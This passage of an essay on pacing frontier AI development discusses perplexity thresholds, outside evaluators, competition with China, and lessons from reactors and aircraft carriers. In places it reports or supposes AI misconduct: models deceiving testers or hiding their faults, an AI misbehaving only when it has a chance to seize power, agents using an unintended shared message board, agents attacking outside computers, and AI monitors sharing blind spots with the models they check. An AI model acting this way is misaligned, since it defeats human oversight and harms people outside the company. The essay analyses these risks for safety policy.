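Within hours, OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. Companies would agree on thresholds and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed one. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

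Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated goal.

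Pre-training perplexity has the advantage of being a number. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems with it that Pachocki himself named. Figures from different companies are hard to compare, a low figure does not show which dangerous things a model can do, perplexity does not reflect improvements made after pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go.

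Larsen and colleagues add that companies could cheat. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to the word "zero", so its perplexity on any text containing that word would be infinite. It would satisfy the limit but could still write excellent software. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and useful as one part of a stricter scheme.

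### Who would check?

Only people inside Anthropic knew that its training run was originally planned for November. Tech Trenches centres its criticism on this, noting that Anthropic announced both the plan and the delay, and will decide when its security is good enough to start. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, since the company decides what counts as capabilities research and what is exempt as safety work. The essay accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. That argument is reasonable, but it is better evidence that the delay happened than that it was useful.

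Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill this gap. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models but still chooses what to leave out. Researchers from METR have since reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was probably the main reason.

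Access helped METR see the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the acceleration was much harder to see in public models alone, and that METR's team had not expected it to be so large. But Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow progress down, so readers must trust METR on the points they would most like to check.

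In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that AI companies have let in outside evaluators without showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also asks what would happen if a test went badly. An outside test that cannot stop a release still provides useful information, but a company under pressure may ignore the results.

Even honest evaluators would struggle to apply some of the rules. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. A waiting period starts when a company trains a model that advances the frontier, so people who dispute the measurement would also dispute whether the rule applies.

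### Would the leading companies benefit?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules written for a few rich companies would let them "close the club behind them". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

A shared ceiling could favour large companies, which can afford more lawyers and may help to decide where it is set. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break competition law, which is one reason to prefer legislation to a private deal. But the leaders would lose some of their advantage under a shared ceiling, because they would have to stop there while weaker companies kept improving until they reached it too. The leaders would gain most if the rules were expensive to follow even below the ceiling,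 or if they could influence when it moved.

OpenAI argues that competition widens choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. It also argues for shared standards, because they would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Both points can be right. Shared standards could preserve most of the competition by covering only the most capable models and leaving companies free to compete on price and usefulness.

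### Would China catch up?

Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. They can train on the output of those models and copy methods that others have shown to work. If American companies held new models back for another six months, their Chinese rivals would go about six months without new models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change.

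Delaying a model's release would reduce the American lead only slightly, but it would also do little to slow AI development, because American companies would keep building better models in private. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would slow development more. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If no agreement could be reached, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. He believes reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead would allow.

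His argument depends on how hard the alignment problem is. If a year or two of extra work would solve it, waiting periods and a few national rules might provide a useful part of that time. If it takes a decade, no delay that one company or country can sustain will be long enough. The American and Chinese governments have so far taken the much smaller step of setting up a joint hotline for reporting AI incidents.

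## Do lessons from reactors and aircraft carriers apply to AI companies?

Amodei compares the waiting periods he proposes to the control rods in a reactor, which absorb neutrons to keep the chain reaction under control. The comparison fits in one way, because developers use each new model to help build the next. But physicists can calculate how a reactor will respond when an operator moves a rod, while forecasts of how a 60-day wait would affect AI development depend on guesses about how much AI speeds up research.

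Amodei believes people can make the risks of AI very small by building it well. In a critical review, thezvi calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, and accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models but disagrees with Amodei about later models.

### The case for borrowing

Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that any organisation using AI where mistakes could be catastrophic must itself be a high-reliability organisation (HRO). He had police forces and navies in mind more than AI developers. In one of his examples, the South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, but also had 2,451 false alarms, 91% of all alarms. Officers could use such a system safely if they had time to check every alarm, but an officer with the same software in a body camera,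 facing someone who may be armed, would not have that time.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has applied the idea to AI developers. In 2021 he called rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. A year later he imagined hundreds of pages of specifications for how an AI should behave in each kind of use and how much error was acceptable.

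Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also deny that AI is too new for lessons from older industries. They point out that large technology companies already keep complex, constantly changing services running with methods like those of other hazardous industries. In their view, Google's error budget works because managers commit in advance to delaying launches. Managers can usually still override the rule, but Google deliberately makes this difficult and requires a postmortem afterwards. However, an outage hurts the company that causes it, so the company has its own reason to prevent one. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

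They also describe "permanent rush cultures". At Chernobyl, managers delayed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could have enough power to meet their quarterly quotas. A late shift that did not recognise the danger then ran the test. The Soviet plant had no commercial rival, so production pressure can evidently arise without one. Merging the AI companies into a single government project would end the race between them, but their staff could still be under pressure to rush.

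Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot simply install a safety culture. A company can copy the visible parts, such as blame-free reviews and official critics, without becoming safer. In experiments on teams, for instance, appointing someone to argue against the majority has had little effect when the others knew the dissent was only a role.

### Engineering without a specification

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks Achiam is asking for something that nobody can write. He used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), he describes how they got such devices to work first time:

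1. They knew exactly what the device had to do, such as output a measurement every few milliseconds within a set margin of error.
2. They knew what heat, vibration and radiation it would have to withstand.
3. They had a model that predicted how the whole device would perform from the properties of its parts, including what would happen if a part failed.
4. They ran tests that produced large amounts of data, and compared the data with the model to find anything they had overlooked.

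Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, fails at the first step because nobody can specify its work in advance. Byrnes imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AI would be valuable because it could work out how to do things that nobody yet knew how to do, and nobody could specify that work for the same reason.

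Byrnes thinks AI companies still need this kind of engineering, and he considers the four steps the minimum. AI systems will have to behave well, without a rehearsal, the first time they have a real chance to seize power permanently, just as the sensor had to work on its first trip to the sun. The specification would probably have to describe an AI's motives instead of its actions, and he says researchers are nowhere near being able to write or test one. He blames companies for racing to build AGI anyway.

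Readers of the essay suggested several ways around the problem, including specifying only the outcomes to prevent, as Nancy Leveson's methods do. An engineer can protect a machine from lightning by keeping it indoors during thunderstorms, without predicting everything the machine will do. Byrnes had already answered a similar suggestion, arguing that an AI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes. The list could consist of "Don't do bad things" if the AI obeyed its spirit, but nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will do so.

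Another reader would accept very high reliability at narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to testing a car only on a warm, dry indoor track. A car that is almost perfect there may still crash in cold rain. Engineers can apply the test results to untested conditions only if they understand the car well enough to know how those conditions will affect it.

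A more hopeful reader pointed out that a company will run a data centre full of AIs. If one in 1,000 misbehaves, the others may catch it. If three AI checkers each missed one dangerous action in 1,000, and their misses were independent, all three would miss the same action only once in a billion. But copies of one model may share blind spots, as human checkers with the same training do, so Dietterich recommends combining different kinds of model.

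Aircraft designers rely on similar multiplication, because they aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and cannot prove it by flying. If the chance of failure in an hour is p, the chance of n hours without one is:

(1 − p)^n

If catastrophes happen at a rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident of meeting a target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours, engineers would therefore need three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. They can instead estimate the risk by combining the known failure rates of separate parts.

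Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* why alignment researchers cannot yet do the same. They have no long record of failure rates, the ways an AI could fail are poorly defined, and the systems keep changing. Unlike a wing, a model may also hide its faults from testers.

Byrnes's argument is convincing about what an AI will choose to do, but it applies much less to the computers that contain it. "Agents in this test cannot contact each other or any outside computer" is an ordinary specification, and engineers can check it every day. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. Achiam's advice would have helped there, even if nobody can specify an AI's motives.

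### Failures that stay hidden

Reliability engineers would call the message board a hidden failure. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the term with tyres. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. The engineer who wrote the review used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. MIRI favours an international ban on building superintelligence.

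Staff find hidden failures by testing their safeguards on purpose, which takes time. If a safeguard breaks f times a year on average, and staff test it every T years and repair it at once, it will be out of order for roughly this share of the time:

f × T / 2

A monitoring program that silently breaks twice a year will be out of order about 8% of the time if it is tested monthly and 2% if it is tested weekly. Automated tests could run every hour. Building them is one of the clearest ways for an AI company to benefit from slack, because the engineers who build them keep benefiting afterwards.

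Testing the model itself is harder. If developers train a model until it passes a test for deception, it may have become honest or learned to deceive the testers better. The engineer fears that this kind of training turns visible failures into hidden ones. In that case, more time for testing helps only if developers keep some of the tests out of training.

The engineer also compares the risks that different industries accept. A well-run refinery tolerates roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a given hazard will kill someone. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a space mission. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was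 higher than three in a million, which is about 1/17,000 of the survey's 5% figure.

The engineer argues that a mature industry facing such a number would stop work immediately. But the number comes from opinions, while a refinery has decades of records about leaks and broken valves. The survey also covers the whole field over many years. The engineer acknowledges that the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI.

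The engineer's request that companies state how much risk remains after their precautions is more practical. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would go out of control from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Such a rating would be more useful for deciding when to stop if the company gave the probability that each word stands for.

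### Six differences that matter for slack

Whether a practice transfers depends on what made it useful. The table compares the organisations in the reliability studies with today's AI companies.

| Feature | Reactors and carriers | AI companies | Effect on slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the technology | Changes over years or decades | New models every few weeks or months | Staff need more of it, but what they learn goes out of date sooner |
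| Knowledge of failure modes | Engineers know most of the main dangers | Many possible dangers, some of them speculative | Time to investigate is more useful, and extra people to follow a checklist are less so |
| Near misses | Fairly few, and some come to light only if staff report them | Many, often with a complete computer record | More useful |
| Who bears the harm | Often the crew or plant staff, and sometimes the public | Mostly people outside the company | As useful to the public, but the company has less reason to pay for it |
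| Regulation | The NRC can shut down a reactor, and the Navy answers to the government | Companies still set many of their own rules | As useful, but easier to cut |
| Reversibility | Crews can wave off a landing, but nobody can undo a large release of radioactivity | Companies can withdraw a model, but not a stolen copy | More useful before training or internal use than just before release |

The second difference, which Karnofsky (2024) explains in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, is that AI's dangers can't be fully listed. American nuclear regulators assess a limited set of events that could damage a reactor core, whereas AI could potentially automate anything a human mind can do. Someone who has to work through a list of known faults gains little from an extra week if the list omits the important one, but a researcher who can follow up a strange result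 might find it.

The third difference is disputed. Raymond Arnold (2022), in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, doubted that the reliability studies would help AI researchers much, because people on carriers and in hospitals repeat similar tasks and usually see the result of a mistake quickly. He suspected that designers of new aircraft would be a better model than pilots.

Since then, AI agents have made near misses common. Anthropic searched 141,000 recorded test runs after the attack on Hugging Face, and a carrier has no comparable record. An investigator at an AI company can learn from thousands of suspicious runs, so an hour of spare time may be more useful there than at a plant with one near miss a month. But Arnold's doubt still applies to the worst case, because a model that would misbehave only when it had a real chance to take control might produce no near misses before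 then.

The fourth and fifth differences affect whether an organisation keeps its slack. A sailor who stops flight operations may be saving his own life, but an AI company's staff usually lose nothing directly when one of its agents attacks a stranger's computers. At Diablo Canyon, the regulator could also shut down the plant, which gave managers a financial reason to tolerate expensive stops. An AI company could therefore keep less slack than a power station even if it needs slack more.

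### Staying ready to stop

After a sailor suspends flight operations on an aircraft carrier, the crew can often resume within minutes, but if an AI company stops a large training run, hundreds of researchers may have nothing to do for weeks. Arnold later argued that careful AI development is hard for organisational reasons as well as technical ones.

When an AI company stops development, researchers waiting for instructions may find themselves work that makes models more capable. If they fear for their jobs, they will press for an early restart. Those who think the stop was a mistake can take their knowledge to a rival. A company that wants to be able to stop therefore needs to have safety projects ready for these researchers and give them some training in advance. This preparation is a kind of slack, and it is easy to cut because it produces nothing until the company stops.

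Someone also has to be able to order the stop. Kroll and colleagues note that letting people raise concerns does not by itself prevent an accident. Engineers warned against launching the *Challenger* in cold weather, and managers listened to them and launched anyway. The organisation has to agree in advance which concerns will force a stop, as with a hold before a launch.

Changing these habits may take longer than developing several generations of models. Arnold found a report from a hospital group that said its serious safety events fell to zero over nine years after it adopted reliability principles. He doubted that they had fallen to zero, but thought such a change might take at least that long. A single self-reported case is weak evidence, and a young company may change faster than a hospital. Still, a company that doesn't learn how to stop until its models are dangerous will probably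 be too late.

Arnold also spent a couple of months trying to find out why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not put more emphasis on high reliability, but his efforts petered out. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a later request from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies for the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. The employees wanted governments to be able to arrange a slowdown but did not ask for an immediate one.

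### Imperfect rules, improved quickly

The nuclear industry took decades to develop its methods of assessing risk. Karnofsky, who helped to devise the safety policies that AI companies began publishing in 2023, argues that AI companies cannot wait that long. He thinks they should treat a safety policy like a product, releasing an imperfect version, finding out what goes wrong and revising it. On this view, critics should worry less about the lack of rigour in an early version and more about how often the company improves it.

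Karnofsky has disclosed a personal interest in the question. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky describes one goal of the earlier versions, which was to make models resist jailbreaks by people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. He reports that the goal was ambitious but achievable, and that busy people in many departments gave it time because Anthropic had announced it publicly. This is some evidence that a written policy can create time slack for safety work.

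The goals for more dangerous models worked badly. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect these models from state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. If Anthropic found that a model was this dangerous, its policy would require it to slow down alone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were not this dangerous, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

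Such pressure is a known danger in banking. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test showing that higher interest rates could hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen and the bank collapsed.

Anthropic removed the pressure by dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. It now publishes reports on the current level of risk and a list of safety goals that its staff consider achievable. The company should find it easier to report honestly when it has less to lose, but its findings also do less to protect the public if they don't oblige it to act. Anthropic could instead have kept the commitment and let outsiders decide whether a model had reached the threshold for a pause, since they would not lose sales by saying it had.

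Rapid revision also makes it hard to tell learning from drift, because drift happens through small changes that each seem reasonable. An outsider can ask whether a company changed a rule because of new evidence about safety or because the rule was hard to follow. By Karnofsky's account, both reasons played a part here. His approach works best for rules that a company can test and correct many times, such as how to block jailbreaks, but a rule about when to stop building a dangerous model may get only one real test.

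### What a day of delay is worth

Reactors and aircraft carriers offer no precedent for a machine that helps design its successor and can also inspect it. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude already writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. As AI speeds up research, a one-day pause puts a company further behind rivals that continue, but AI can also help the company get more checking done that day.

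Suppose a thorough check of a new model used to take ten days: eight to run experiments and two for people to decide what to test and what the results mean. If AI makes the experiments 20 times as fast, they take 0.4 days and the whole check takes 2.4. A 14-day wait then allows as much checking as 58 days did before. If AI has also made research five times as fast, the 14-day wait means forgoing as much research as a 70-day wait did before.

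Human judgement is now the slow part of the check. It would still take two days even if the experiments took no time, so the check could never become more than five times as fast. If a second expert could share the judgement equally, the check would take 1.4 days, and the company could do as much checking in the 14-day wait as it did in 100 days before. As AI does more of the work, a company gains more from having spare experts and less from waiting without them.

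AI checkers can share the faults of the AI they are checking, so companies could check the work with a model from another developer, or save their experts' time for the faults that AI is worst at finding. Dietterich would go further and have AI watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and give it the power to halt operations. That would protect against mistakes by tired or hurried people, but staff would have to trust the system they were supposed to be checking.

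Some evidence takes months to gather however fast the AI is, because researchers need time to recruit human participants and run a trial. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to a model because it could no longer show that the risk of the model helping to make weapons was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A two-week wait would have ended long before the trial's results came in.

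Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude once AI starts to improve itself. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. At the checking speed in the example with one expert, staff could do as much checking in that time as they would have done in about 350 days at the old speed, though they would have to start again with each new model. That is close to the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Lifland's estimate of many years already allows for the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research.
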